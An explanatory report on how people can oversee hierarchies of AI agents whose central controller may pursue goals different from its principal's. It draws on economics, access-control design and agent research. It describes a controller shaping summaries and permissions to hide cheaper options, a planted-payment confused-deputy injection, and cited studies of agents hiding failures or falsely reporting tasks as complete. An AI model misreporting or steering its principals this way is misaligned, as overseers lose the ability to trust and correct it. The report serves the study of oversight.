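# Human oversight of AI hierarchies whose central controller may pursue different goals

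## A person, a central controller and the agents below it

An AI agent is a program, today usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as searching, writing files, sending messages or placing orders. Developers increasingly run several agents together, often with one in charge of the rest. A person gives the lead agent a goal, and it divides the work among the other agents, collects their results and reports to the person.

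Such a hierarchy has three roles. The principal is the person or organisation that the system should serve. The controller is the AI agent at the top, which assigns work, collects reports and answers to the principal. Each local agent does part of the work and reports to the controller. Developers often call the controller an "orchestrator" and a local agent a "subagent". Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, define an orchestrator as an agent that distributes tasks to specialised agents and facilitates their actions.

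This arrangement works well as long as the controller pursues what the principal wants. Goal divergence is a difference between the controller's goals and the principal's. It can go unnoticed for a long time because the controller also writes the account that the principal reads.

### One order, from instruction to report

In an invented example, a purchasing manager at a wholesaler uses a controller with 20 local agents, each responsible for one group of products. Together the agents place 1,000 supplier orders a week, about 50 each. The manager has told the controller to keep the warehouse stocked at a reasonable cost, but the wholesaler scores it only on the share of orders that arrive on time.

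On Monday printer paper runs low, and the controller tells the office-supplies agent to buy 200 cartons. The agent collects two quotes. One supplier charges $20.00 a carton and delivers on time 90 per cent of the time. The other charges $21.50 and delivers on time 99 per cent of the time. The agent sends both quotes to the controller and asks for permission to order. The controller approves the more expensive quote, and the agent places the order. The paper arrives on Thursday, and the agent reports the delivery. On Friday the manager reads in the controller's weekly summary that 1,000 orders were placed, 98 per cent were on time and spending was within budget. The summary is accurate, but it does not mention the cheaper quote.

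Whether the controller chose badly depends on what a late delivery costs. Suppose a late load of paper costs the wholesaler $500, mostly in rush purchases. The cheaper supplier then has an expected cost of 200 × $20.00 + 0.10 × $500 = $4,050, and the more expensive one 200 × $21.50 + 0.01 × $500 = $4,305. The manager would have chosen the cheaper supplier and saved $255 on average. The controller prefers the more expensive one, which scores 0.99 against 0.90, and would do so at any price within the budget. The manager would agree only if a late delivery cost more than $300 ÷ 0.09, or about $3,333. If 100 of the week's 1,000 orders lead to the same average loss as the printer paper, the wholesaler loses $25,500 a week on average, although no agent has lied or broken a rule.

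### The principal-agent problem

Economists have studied this situation for decades, with people in all the roles. A principal who lacks the time or skill to do a job delegates it to an agent. Delegation can go wrong because the agent may have its own goals and may also know things that the principal does not. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, argue that systems of language-model agents have both features, so researchers should study them with economists' existing tools. They use the economists' term "agency loss" for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and the one the system produced. In the printer paper example, the agency loss is $255.

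The loss requires both features. If the controller weighed cost and punctuality as the manager does, it would not matter that it saw quotes she never saw. If checking every quote took her no time, she could overrule the controller. But at three minutes an order, checking 1,000 orders a week would take her 50 hours, more than a full-time job. Rauba and colleagues make the general point that monitoring becomes impractical once it takes longer than the task itself. They add two obstacles that are milder with a human employee. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's reasons from its internal calculations, and the explanation a model gives for a decision may not match the reasoning that led to it.

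The principal may lack information about what the agent does after delegation. This is hidden action, and economists call the resulting problem moral hazard. Rauba and colleagues illustrate it with a gold mine where a good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. A worker makes a good find two times in three if he digs hard and one time in three if he idles, but the owner cannot see how hard he digs. At a fixed wage, the worker has no reason to dig hard, and the owner can expect $1,000. A bonus of $100 for each good find gives the worker a reason to dig hard, and the owner's expected profit rises to about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

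That solution works because gold is exactly what the owner wants. The wholesaler cannot watch every choice its controller makes, so it has tried the same solution and rewards a result, punctual delivery. But punctual delivery is only part of what the manager wants, and the reward now leads the controller to pursue a different goal from hers. (Goals can also diverge when nobody has picked the wrong measure.) The hidden action might be an instruction from the controller to the office-supplies agent to stop asking the slower supplier for quotes. Even if the manager inspected every invoice, she would not see that a quote was missing.

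The missing information may also be a fact about the agent that predates the delegation. This is called hidden type, and it leads to adverse selection. The textbook example is a used car whose seller knows it is defective. Suppose the wholesaler tries out two controllers for a week each, and the manager reads every order during the trial. Both choose cheap suppliers. One would keep doing so after she stopped reading, while the other would switch to fast, expensive suppliers, but the manager cannot tell from the trial which is which. Used-car buyers who cannot recognise quality refuse to pay extra for it, so sellers of good cars withdraw. Something similar could presumably happen to a developer who spends money making a controller trustworthy but cannot prove that it is.

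The economic model does not fit the software perfectly. Rauba and colleagues concede that the line between hidden type and hidden action blurs when no contract separates before from after. They suggest using deployment as the dividing line, which for the wholesaler is the day the controller starts to place real orders. Gabison and Xian point out that an agency relationship normally requires both sides to agree, and a language model cannot consent to anything. Another concern is that economists' models assume agents who consistently maximise something. Rauba and colleagues reply that developers train language-model agents to optimise an objective, so the assumption may suit them better than it suits people. These objections matter little in the printer-paper example, because a controller that repeatedly picks the punctual supplier at the manager's expense is, for this argument, pursuing punctuality,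 whatever happens inside it.

### Two problems, one above the other

The controller also delegates tasks, such as buying packaging, to local agents. The agent buying packaging may report that it compared five suppliers when it looked at two. This is a hidden action, this time hidden from the controller. The controller also can't tell beforehand which of its 20 local agents is prone to such shortcuts, so that tendency is a hidden type. Gabison and Xian compare the structure to a firm, where principal-agent problems occur at several levels at once.

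The hierarchy contains two principal-agent problems. In the upper one, the manager is the principal and the controller is her agent. In the lower one, the controller acts as principal over the local agents. Rauba and colleagues focus largely on the lower problem, so their paper calls the supervising agent "the principal". Here, "principal" alone means the person or organisation at the very top. The paper also explains why the controller cannot watch everything, even though it never tires. A language model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and the controller's window may not hold everything that all the local agents have read and written. A controller that did read all of it would be repeating their work, which would leave little point in delegating.

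The main concern here is the upper problem, which good local agents do not solve. If all 20 agents serve the controller perfectly, the wholesaler still gets the controller's preference for fast suppliers, carried out without error 1,000 times a week.

### Why developers build hierarchies

The most obvious reason to divide work among agents is speed, since they can work on separate pieces at the same time. OpenAI offers developers a multi-agent mode with its GPT-6.2 models, still in beta in late 2026. In this mode, a "root agent" starts subagents, sends them messages, waits for their results and writes the final answer. By default, up to three subagents can be active at once. OpenAI says the "ultra" setting in ChatGPT works this way too, so ordinary users may be using the same design without knowing it.

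Another reason to use subagents is the limited context window. OpenAI's *Subagents*, a guide to its coding assistant Codex, describes how useful information gets buried when search results, test logs and error messages fill the main conversation, and how a model's performance falls as less relevant detail piles up. Subagents keep that detail in their own context windows and return summaries. Anthropic gives the same reason for the subagents in its coding assistant, Claude Code, and adds specialisation and cost. A developer can give each subagent its own instructions and a restricted set of tools, and can run simple tasks on a cheaper model.

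Adding agents helps only up to a point. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 the largest gain came from going from one agent to ten. A hundred agents did far better than ten or thirty when all had two hours, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time. A paper by researchers at Microsoft and Berkeley reports a task that only a team could finish, but for now extra agents seem mainly to save time. Purchase orders are about as favourable a case for adding agents as possible, because they hardly depend on one another.

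Saving context this way leaves the person at the top with less information. A local agent condenses what it has seen into a summary for the controller, and the controller condenses 20 summaries into one for the manager. In the example program that OpenAI supplies for its multi-agent mode, three agents review a piece of code, and the program then keeps only the root agent's final answer. That is a sensible default for a code review, but it means the user reads one agent's account of what the others found.

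### Flat groups and deeper trees

A central hierarchy is only one way to organise a group of agents. *A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) classifies designs along five axes. Moore proposes the axes as a way to compare designs and did not aim to test which works best.

His first axis is control. At one end, a single top agent makes most of the decisions and instructs the others, as in the purchasing example. At the other end, no agent leads, and the agents decide by voting or by adjusting to their neighbours. The 20 purchasing agents could, for example, share a list of orders and divide it among themselves. Hybrids lie in between, including hierarchies with several levels. The controller might direct four coordinators, each with five local agents below it. Each added level adds a step of delegation. With coordinators, the manager's wishes pass through three acts of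 delegation instead of two before anyone buys paper, and the number of principal-agent pairs rises from 21 to 25.

Moore objects to central control mainly because it creates a single point of failure. In his account, a flat group survives the loss of any member but may struggle to act coherently as it grows. He is concerned with controllers that break down, but a controller whose goals diverge is a failure at the same point, and one that is harder to notice because everything keeps running.

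Moore treats the flow of information as a separate axis from control. Instructions can run down, reports can run up, and agents on the same level can inform each other, in almost any combination with central or shared control. He warns that leaders need to hear from below to know the conditions there, but are overwhelmed if they hear everything. For oversight, the separation means that central control doesn't require all information to reach the manager through the controller. The warehouse could send her its delivery records directly while the controller still made every decision.

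The remaining axes are whether roles are fixed or emerge during the work, whether different levels plan over different time spans, and whether the lines of communication can change. The purchasing system is simple on all three, since each local agent keeps its product group, the controller plans the week while the local agents handle single orders, and each local agent communicates only with the controller.

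Commercial products already mix these forms. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* contrasts ordinary subagents, whose work the main agent manages throughout, with "agent teams", whose members can message each other, pick tasks from a shared list and take instructions directly from the user. A lead agent still assigns work and combines the results, so these teams are less hierarchical but not completely flat. Anthropic labels the feature experimental and leaves it off by default. Understanding AI describes a similar shift at OpenAI, from the strict hierarchies of its 2025 designs towards agents that form their own structure to suit the task.

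### The distance between the principal and the local agents

Gabison and Xian, who write mainly about legal liability for harm done by agents, observe that a hierarchy separates the principal from the local agents more than from the head agent, their term for the controller. The principal may therefore find the local agents harder to control or monitor directly, and also becomes more prone to manipulation by the head agent. They call this combination "diminished control". They also note that a human overseer may deal only with the head agent, while the exchanges below it start without any human involvement.

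Both claims come from analysis, not from a new experiment. The claim about distance hardly needs one, since it follows from who talks to whom. The claim about manipulation concerns the controller's opportunity to mislead the manager. She receives only one account of the week, and it comes from the controller, whose own decisions it describes. If the controller leaves out the cheaper quotes, or presents the fast suppliers as the only ones available, she has nothing to check the account against. Whether any given controller does this is a separate question that requires evidence.

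The distance between the person and the lower agents is partly a design choice. Anthropic lets users contact team members directly, and OpenAI's Agents API, another service for developers, keeps each subagent's history for users who doubt the main agent's answer. But users need time to read these histories. Gabison and Xian had in mind systems of up to some tens of agents and doubted that groups of a hundred or more would soon be practical. Understanding AI reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together on a single mathematical problem. A manager with 20 local agents can open a few histories and see how they chose the paper, but if she had 10,000 agents, the same number of histories would cover almost none of the work.

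## How tasks and permissions pass down

Before the office-supplies agent requests its first price quote, the controller has split the week's restocking into tasks, chosen that agent to buy the paper, written its instructions, selected the background information to include, and given it tools and credentials. The controller makes these decisions on the manager's behalf, and she doesn't see them unless she checks. Part of what she wanted can be lost at each step.

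### Splitting the task and choosing an agent

To split a task, the controller has to work out which pieces depend on others. Work on paper and packaging can proceed at the same time, but nobody can place an order before the quotes arrive. In *SemaClaw*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) complain that the supposed controller often does most of the reasoning internally and never produces a plan that anyone could check. In their open-source framework, a language model first writes the plan as a graph, with links that show which subtasks need the results of others. An ordinary program then runs the subtasks in order. The manager could read the graph on Monday morning, before any money is spent. She couldn't tell from it whether a different split would have been better, but she would at least notice if it had no step for comparing prices.

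The controller must also decide whether to delegate, and to whom. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a guide to Claude Code, the main agent decides based on the user's request, the current context and a short description that the developer writes for each subagent. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eight models make such choices on 166 work tasks, from literature surveys to online retail, each with an ideal delegation plan. The plan called for subagents in 89 tasks, and the main agent could manage the other 77 alone. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol used subagents for 93.5 per cent of the tasks that needed none, while MiniMax-M3 worked alone on 79.7 per cent of the tasks that called for subagents.

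Delegation also depended heavily on which subagents were available. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash could choose only among general-purpose subagents, it failed to delegate in 52.8 per cent of the tasks that called for it. When the list included specialists such as a financial analyst, the failure rate fell to 16.8 per cent, but needless delegation rose from 9.0 to 57.1 per cent.

Even when Ding and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model the ideal plans for delegation, it completed tasks only about as often as a single agent did. On the tasks it completed, it took about 13 per cent fewer steps but cost roughly 3.2 times as much by their cost index. The ideal plans reflect the researchers' own judgement and favour parallel work, so the exact error rates deserve some caution. But the differences between models are too large for the choice of plans to explain them.

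### What a local agent receives

A Claude Code subagent normally starts with a fresh context and does not see the conversation between the user and the main agent. Anthropic tells developers that the prompt is the only content they pass down, so it has to include any earlier decision the subagent needs. The main agent writes this prompt even when the user picks the subagent by name, because the user's message still goes to the main agent. Suppose the manager once told her controller that a late load of paper costs about $500. If the controller's prompt says only "buy 200 cartons, punctual delivery matters", the office-supplies agent will not receive the $500 figure.

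Users can also keep standing instructions in a file, which most subagents load. The built-in search and planning subagents don't load it, to save time and money, and developers can turn it off for their own subagents, so a rule in the file reaches only some local agents. Anthropic offers one way around this, a "fork" that copies the whole conversation so far. But a fork also gets exactly the same tools as its parent, so the developer can't restrict its tools.

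If the developer lists no tools for a subagent, Anthropic lets it inherit those of the main conversation, minus a fixed set of exclusions. The inherited tools include connections to outside services through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to tools). So by default a subagent gets most of the main conversation's tools but little of its background. The exclusions include the tool for asking the user a question, so an ordinary subagent that is unsure what the user meant can't use that tool to ask.

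Besides restricting the list of tools, developers can attach a "hook", a script that runs before each action and can block it. In Anthropic's example, the script keeps a database agent read-only by scanning each command for words such as INSERT and DELETE and blocking any command that contains one. On a Mac or Linux machine, however, the hook fails and blocks nothing if the script isn't marked as executable. And if the subagent's file is in a project folder that the user hasn't marked as trusted, Claude Code skips the hooks in that file but still runs the subagent.

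A developer can also set a subagent's permission mode, which determines when it must ask before acting. But if the main conversation accepts file edits automatically, the subagent does too, and Claude Code ignores any stricter setting on the subagent. Permissions can also grow as they pass down, because a developer may connect a subagent to an outside service that the main agent can't reach. This is reasonable enough in a coding assistant, where a user who has switched off the prompts presumably doesn't want 20 subagents to bring them back. However, anyone relying on a subagent's restrictions has to know its parent's mode.

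### Williamson's model of control loss

The economist Oliver Williamson modelled this kind of loss in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) to explain why firms do not grow without limit. He argued that instructions lose some of their intent each time they pass down a level, so a firm with more levels spends more of its effort on things its leaders never wanted. In the simplest version of the model, a fraction a of the principal's intent survives each handover, so a^k survives k handovers.

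With a = 0.95 and k = 3, the result is 0.95³, or about 0.86. This can be read as the share of orders that the agents place as the manager would have placed them. The original purchasing system has two handovers, so the share is 0.95² = 0.9025, and about 98 of the week's 1,000 orders differ from what she would have chosen. A layer of coordinators adds a third handover and raises that number to about 143. To keep that number at 50 with three handovers, a would have to be about 0.983. The value 0.95 is an illustration and was not measured in AI agents.

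The model assumes that every handover loses the same fraction. The wholesaler's handovers probably don't, because it scores the controller only on punctuality, which makes the first handover the weakest. Suppose the first handover preserves 0.90 and the two below it preserve 0.99 each. The total is about 0.88, much as before, but improving the first handover now helps more than improving the others. Raising it to 0.99 would bring the total to 0.97, while making both lower handovers perfect would bring it only to 0.90.

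The formula also assumes that the losses are independent. If each of three handovers spoils 50 out of 1,000 orders, 950 survive when they all spoil the same orders and 850 survive when they all spoil different ones. The formula gives 857, so for small losses it is close to the worst case. Overlap seems likely, because a subagent in Claude Code runs by default on the same model as the agent that starts it, and two copies of one model may well misread a phrase in the same way. Overlap reduces the total number of spoiled orders but makes the errors harder to detect, since an agent that shares a misunderstanding has no reason to question it.

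One loss can also cause others. When an agent's context fills up, some systems replace the history with a summary, and Zhu and colleagues warn that the summary may silently drop a constraint the user stated early on. If that happens, the agent works from a faulty summary, and later handovers fall below 0.95 because an earlier one failed. The formula's result is then too optimistic.

The simple formula leaves out feedback. If questions and checks repair half of what each handover loses, the loss per handover falls from 5 to 2.5 per cent, and the share that survives three handovers rises from about 0.86 to 0.93 (0.975³). This gain depends largely on whether a local agent can ask someone who knows the answer. Reports also lose information on the way up.

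The formula treats every part of the intent alike, which is its biggest simplification when the controller has goals of its own. Such a controller drops the manager's concern about cost and keeps her concern about punctuality in order after order, rather than losing a random 5 per cent of her intent. The formula describes how a well-meaning hierarchy drifts and gives a reason to keep hierarchies shallow, but it is little help in understanding a hierarchy whose controller steers it towards different goals.

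### Valid credentials without a valid purpose

Authentication establishes who is making a request, while authorisation establishes whether that party may do this particular thing. A chain of agents can carry out an action that is authenticated but not authorised. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem, in which each handover compresses or drops some context until an action carries valid credentials but no longer reflects what the person authorised.

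In one invented case, a user asks a controller to summarise the invoices in an inbox. An outsider has planted a payment request in one of the messages. The controller passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user's permission covered reading only. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment service finds nothing wrong when it checks who is calling, and the payment goes through. Security researchers call a program like the finance agent a "confused deputy", because someone without authority has got it to use its own authority.

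The problem can arise without an outsider. When the wholesaler's controller sends the paper order to the more expensive supplier, the login belongs to the wholesaler, which is within its credit limit. The supplier's website can't check whether the manager wanted that supplier, because nothing in the request records her wishes.

Ordinary access systems offer limited help here. Many services use OAuth, the standard behind the screens that ask whether an app may read one's files. A typical OAuth permission lets an app read files without limiting it to particular files, a particular task or the time the task takes. Surapani and colleagues want each delegation to come with an "authorization envelope", a machine-readable statement of the permitted operations, the objects and recipients they may involve, the time window, and how many more times an agent may delegate.

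### Narrowing permissions at each handover

Suppose the printer paper order passes through a coordinator between the controller and the local agent. Once the two quotes arrive, the permission envelopes might shrink like this.

| Handover | Task | Amount | Recipient | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager to controller | Restock all 20 product groups | $20,000 an order | Any approved supplier | This quarter |
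| Controller to coordinator | Restock five groups, including office supplies | $10,000 an order | Approved suppliers for those groups | This week |
| Coordinator to office-supplies agent | Buy 200 cartons of printer paper, once | $4,300 | The two suppliers that quoted | Until Tuesday evening |

An action is permitted only if it fits every row. The office-supplies agent can't buy from a third supplier, order 400 cartons at either price, or buy more on Wednesday. If the invoice case had worked this way, the read-only limit would have stayed attached to the credential, and the payment service would have refused the payment.

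For this to work, an agent must be able to add limits but not remove them. Macaroons, a kind of access token that Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014, achieve this with a chain of signatures. The service that issues the token computes the first signature, s₀, from a secret key. Anyone who adds a restriction computes a new signature from the old one and the text of the restriction, as in s₁ = H(s₀, restriction 1) and s₂ = H(s₁, restriction 2), then passes on the new signature without the old one. The function H is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, so an agent holding s₂ can't recover s₁ and remove the second restriction. The service knows the key, so it can recompute the chain and compare the final signature with the one it received.

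Unlike a basic macaroon, a signed chain of grants records who added each restriction. The manager signs her grant to the controller with her own key. The controller then signs a narrower grant to the coordinator and attaches the manager's grant, and each agent below does the same. The supplier's website, or a gateway in front of it, can then trace the order back to the manager and check that no grant exceeds the one above it. Surapani and colleagues describe a proposal of this kind, the Agent Identity Protocol, which combines an agent's identity, its reduced authority and evidence of where that authority came from. They call this and similar designs early proposals. The services that receive the requests would have to adopt them, and everyone involved would need a shared vocabulary for the limits.

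A token can remain valid after it is no longer needed. If the manager finds 200 cartons in a back room on Monday afternoon, the agent can still buy more until Tuesday evening unless someone revokes the permission. Limits on single actions can also fail to limit their combined effect. Without the word "once" in the last row, the agent could place ten orders of $4,300 each. Surapani and colleagues regard a related problem as largely unsolved, in which an agent combines several permitted readings into knowledge that nobody authorised.

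Narrowing permissions only partly protects against a controller with different goals. The two quotes are $4,000 and $4,300, so both fit every row, and the controller may still choose the wrong one. The controller also writes the second row, so only the manager's own row binds it. It could restrict the coordinator to suppliers that deliver on time at least 95 per cent of the time, which would exclude the cheaper paper supplier, at 90 per cent, before anyone asked it for a quote. Every check would pass because the new permission is narrower than the old one, and the restriction would look like careful security to an outsider.

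### The "Intelligent AI Delegation" framework

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), describes what a careful delegator would do from start to finish. In their view, delegation involves transferring authority and responsibility as well as dividing up work. Their framework covers both human and AI delegators, so it applies to the manager and to her controller.

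Under the framework, a delegator should first assess the task on eleven characteristics, including how much harm a failure would do, whether anyone can undo the result, how hard it is to verify and how subjective success is. The delegator should also look at the agent's current state: its workload, how full its context window is and which further agents it relies on. Delegation adds overhead, so the framework exempts tasks that are short, predictable and unimportant, which probably include reordering pens.

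Next, the delegator should write a specification that covers the agent's role, the resources it may use, how often it reports and what proof of competence it must show. The two sides should agree on monitoring before the work begins, and on whether the agent only carries out a narrow task or may split it and delegate parts. Permissions should shrink at each step to what the subtask needs. Tomašev and colleagues propose doing this with Delegation Capability Tokens, built on macaroons or a similar design. In their example, the token only lets an agent read one Google Drive folder.

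Their most distinctive idea is "contract-first decomposition", in which a delegator hands over a task only if someone can check the outcome precisely. If a piece is too subjective or takes too many resources to check, the delegator splits it again until each piece can be checked with the available methods, such as automated tests. In the printer-paper order, it is easy to verify that 200 cartons arrived on Thursday, but nobody can verify that the cost was "reasonable" until the manager puts a price on lateness. Once she writes down the $500, a short program could compare the expected costs and catch the controller's mistake.

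Some goals are hard to split into parts that can be checked separately. A thousand orders can each pass their checks while the wholesaler comes to depend on one supplier, which no check on an individual order would reveal. Further splitting may also add levels, and in Williamson's model each level loses some of the intent. An extra level can still be worthwhile if it makes checks possible. Four handovers with checks that repair half the loss preserve about 0.90 of the intent (0.975⁴), compared with 0.86 for three handovers without checks.

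In a longer chain, the framework relies on signed statements. If A delegates to B and B to C, then B verifies C's work and passes the evidence up, and A checks both B's own work and whether B verified C's properly. This is sensible when B is honest but may be careless. If B is a controller that favours fast suppliers, however, its signed statement that it compared the quotes fairly proves only that it made the statement. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that A must trust B's ability to verify, and they suggest that a third party certify B's monitoring, but a certificate of competence would not show what B is trying to achieve.

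Tomašev and colleagues also want an agent to stop at a request that is harmless but ambiguous in context and check it with the delegator or a person. People in organisations carry out a wide range of orders without thinking about them, a range that management theorists call the "zone of indifference". Tomašev and colleagues argue that current models similarly comply with whatever doesn't trip a safety rule, so a small misunderstanding can pass down the whole chain. The simple a^k formula leaves out the correction that such checks would provide. They would help most where the agent has enough background to notice a problem, which a fresh context with a one-paragraph prompt often won't supply.

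Tomašev and colleagues propose this framework without reporting any experiments. Some of its parts are well established, including macaroons and the rule that a program should have only the privileges it needs. The capability tokens, the added fields for existing protocols, and the open markets where agents bid for tasks under automatically enforced contracts are only designs, and they call their protocol extensions illustrative. They also describe how far current standards fall short of what they want. By their account, MCP gives an agent either full use of a tool or none, with no built-in way to allow only reading. Under A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, a task counts as finished once an agent marks it so.

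## How reports and feedback pass up and back

On Friday the manager reads a summary of about 300 words covering a week in which her agents placed 1,000 orders. She wants it short, so most of what the agents saw and did has to be left out, and the local agents and the controller choose what to include. She can only give feedback on what she has read, and that feedback goes back by the same route.

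### From the full record to the manager's page

A local agent's full record contains everything it read, wrote and did: both quotes for paper, the suppliers' web pages, its request for permission and the controller's answer. The controller normally receives a summary. In *The Harness Effect*, Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026) describe one version of this arrangement, sold by their employer, Writer, Inc. A subagent reads and searches in its own context and returns at most 8 kilobytes of text, roughly 1,300 words. Its citations are passed separately, as metadata that the controller's model does not read. A person could look up the sources later, but the controller acts without them.

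The same system condenses the controller's own history once it fills 80 per cent of the available space. A cheaper model writes the condensed version and must keep the user's requirements word for word. This rule is a good answer to Zhu and colleagues' worry about constraints that silently disappear, but it does not protect what a subagent found.

Suppose each of the wholesaler's 20 agents sends the controller a weekly 500-word report on 50 orders. The agents already leave out a great deal, since they have only ten words per order. That is enough for a supplier, a price and a delivery date, but probably not the rejected quote. The controller then reduces the 10,000 words it receives to 300, cutting 97 per cent of the text. This leaves an average of 15 words per agent, or about a third of a word per order.

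The controller can shape the manager's picture of the week without writing anything false. A page of true statements about punctuality would give her a different picture from a page of true statements about prices. The 300-word limit isn't much of an excuse for leaving out costs. If 100 orders resembled the printer-paper order, where the controller paid $300 more to get the faster supplier, it could tell her in 11 words: "On 100 orders I chose faster suppliers, which cost $30,000 more."

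### The data-processing inequality

If the office-supplies agent leaves the cheaper quote out of its report, the controller can't recover it by rewriting the report. Information theory has a general result to this effect, the data-processing inequality: rewriting a report cannot add information about what happened. Let Y be what happened, C the full record, M₁ the local agent's report, written from C alone, and M₂ the controller's summary, written from M₁ alone. Then

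I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M₁) ≥ I(Y; M₂)

Here, I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits, and one bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give an intuitive argument for why this also limits how accurately a reader can guess from the report. Anyone who has the record could write the report themselves and draw the same conclusion as its reader, so the best possible guess from the record is never worse than the best possible one from the report.

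Suppose the office-supplies agent overpays for something in half of all weeks, and its record always shows the overpayment. The agent mentions the overpayment in half of those weeks, and the controller passes on half of those mentions. Neither ever reports an overpayment that did not happen. The manager wants to know whether the agent overpaid this week.

| What she reads | Information about the overpayment | Share of weeks she gets wrong, at best |
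|---|---|---|
| The full record | 1 bit | 0% |
| The agent's report | 0.31 bits | 25% |
| The controller's summary | 0.14 bits | 37.5% |
| Nothing | 0 bits | 50% |

The inequality applies only when the writer has no other source of information. A controller that reads 20 reports may notice that all 20 agents have moved to the same supplier, which no single report shows. Likewise, a manager who gets delivery records directly from the warehouse can learn things that the controller's summary leaves out, which can help her detect a controller whose goals have diverged.

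The inequality also assumes that the reader makes perfect use of the information she has. Tran and Kiela used it to argue that one agent with the full context should do at least as well as several agents that pass messages, given the same total amount of reasoning. They tested this with Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini models on questions that require combining several facts. The single agent was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every reasoning budget except the smallest. But they accept that the guarantee fails when an agent uses a long context badly. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) points out that the ranking in Tran and Kiela's experiments reversed when they heavily corrupted the context. *PACE* (2026) adds that the bound is less useful when a task needs separate contexts or parallel tools. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which several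 agents do better when the benefit of shorter contexts exceeds the loss from condensed messages. Stronger models gain less because they can already find what matters in a cluttered context.

The manager can't use the full record, since checking 1,000 orders would take her 50 hours. A 300-word summary can be more useful to her, but only if the controller includes the information she needs.

A false report can also make a reader abandon a correct answer. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) tested this on five benchmarks with five receiving models, keeping the task and the receiver's own evidence fixed while varying the message from another agent. Messages often helped receivers that would otherwise have been wrong, but incorrect messages changed up to 32 per cent of answers that would have been right. In 94 per cent of the harmful cases audited, the receiver had copied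 the sender's wrong answer. Because the study tested models reading messages from other models, its results apply to reports from local agents to the controller. People may well respond differently to the controller's summaries.

### Three explanations for a missing quote

Suppose the manager learns a month later that there was a $20.00 quote. One explanation is honest compression, where the controller reasonably judged that she would not need the detail. Another is careless omission, where she did need it and the controller failed to notice. A third is selective reporting, where the controller left the quote out because it would have changed her decision.

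All three controllers can produce the same 300 words. If they do, she can't tell from the words which kind she has. Under Bayes' rule, evidence should change a belief only if it is more likely under one explanation than under another. If she put the chance of selective reporting at 5 per cent before Friday, she should keep it there afterwards. Asking the controller helps little, because all three could answer "I was keeping it short".

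With the full records of many weeks, she could check whether the omissions lean one way. If every missing quote was a cheaper one, carelessness would seem a less likely explanation, since careless omissions would be expected to hide bargains about as often as overpayments. This evidence is limited, because carelessness can lean one way too. Language-model agents appear to omit failures much more readily than successes, though no one has shown that they plan to.

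Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, measured this tendency. They call it "agentic upward deception", after research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. Let g be the goal, τ the full record and R the final report, and let Φ be 1 if a task looks successful and 0 if it looks failed. Upward deception occurs when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g)

that is, when the report looks like a success and the record shows a failure. The definition doesn't mention intent. Guo and colleagues ran 11 models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools and missing files, and nobody told the agents to lie. When the agents could not open the file they were supposed to read, the share of cases in which they did not report the failure ranged from 27.5 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 97.5 per cent for Kimi K2. In another test the right file was unreadable but a file with a similar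 name was available, and GLM-4.5 silently answered from the wrong file 90 per cent of the time. Instructions designed to prevent this had only a limited effect, and strict output formats made the problem worse. That should worry anyone whose weekly summary is a form with fixed boxes.

Those models are at least a year old, and their exact rates may not apply to current ones, but the behaviour has not disappeared. *DecepEval* (2026) describes an agent that had to revoke a login credential. It recognised that it could not reach the system and that its verification was incomplete, but it reported the job as completed. In all three kinds of task tested, agents deceived more often when the researchers added incentives to do so. *DecepEval* also concludes that an agent can deceive without inventing facts.

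The Friday summary shows how much the test depends on Φ. If success means punctual deliveries within budget, the report and the record both pass, and there is no deception. If it means the lowest expected cost when a late load costs $500, the report still passes but the record fails. So applying the test requires knowing what the manager wanted as well as having a full copy of the record.

### Failures that never reached the controller

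Omissions do a lot of damage even when the controller has no apparent reason to mislead anyone. In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) asked four models to look up simple facts: book publication years, Nobel laureates' ages, economic growth rates and product launch years. Each set had older facts that the models could have learned in training and newer ones that they could not.

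They compared four arrangements. A model answered from memory, searched the web itself, acted as a controller that had to delegate every part of the question, or acted as a controller that could choose whether to delegate. The controllers could not search and received only the final answers of their local agents, which ran on the same model and started each task with a fresh context. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

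| Arrangement | Older facts | Newer facts |
|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Controller, optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Controller, forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

The delegating systems did worse on the newer facts even though they could run more searches. For a question about five books, the single agent could make ten searches, while the controller could start ten local agents with two searches each. GPT-5 had the largest drop. On questions about economic growth in 2025, it got 89 per cent right when it searched alone, 43 per cent with optional delegation and 35 per cent with forced delegation.

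Failed page visits seem to be part of the reason. Many websites block automated visitors and return an error. A single agent sees the error and can try another site, but a controller learns of it only if the local agent reports it. In one case, the controller told a local agent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked the visit. The agent didn't report this, and the controller kept sending requests that were blocked in the same way. Where a site had blocked a visit, single agents still got about 73 per cent of the answers right, compared with 54 per cent when delegation was forced and 52 per cent when it was optional. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the delegating systems were blocked more often and possibly on harder questions. Stojanovska and colleagues say only that the unreported errors may contribute to the gap.

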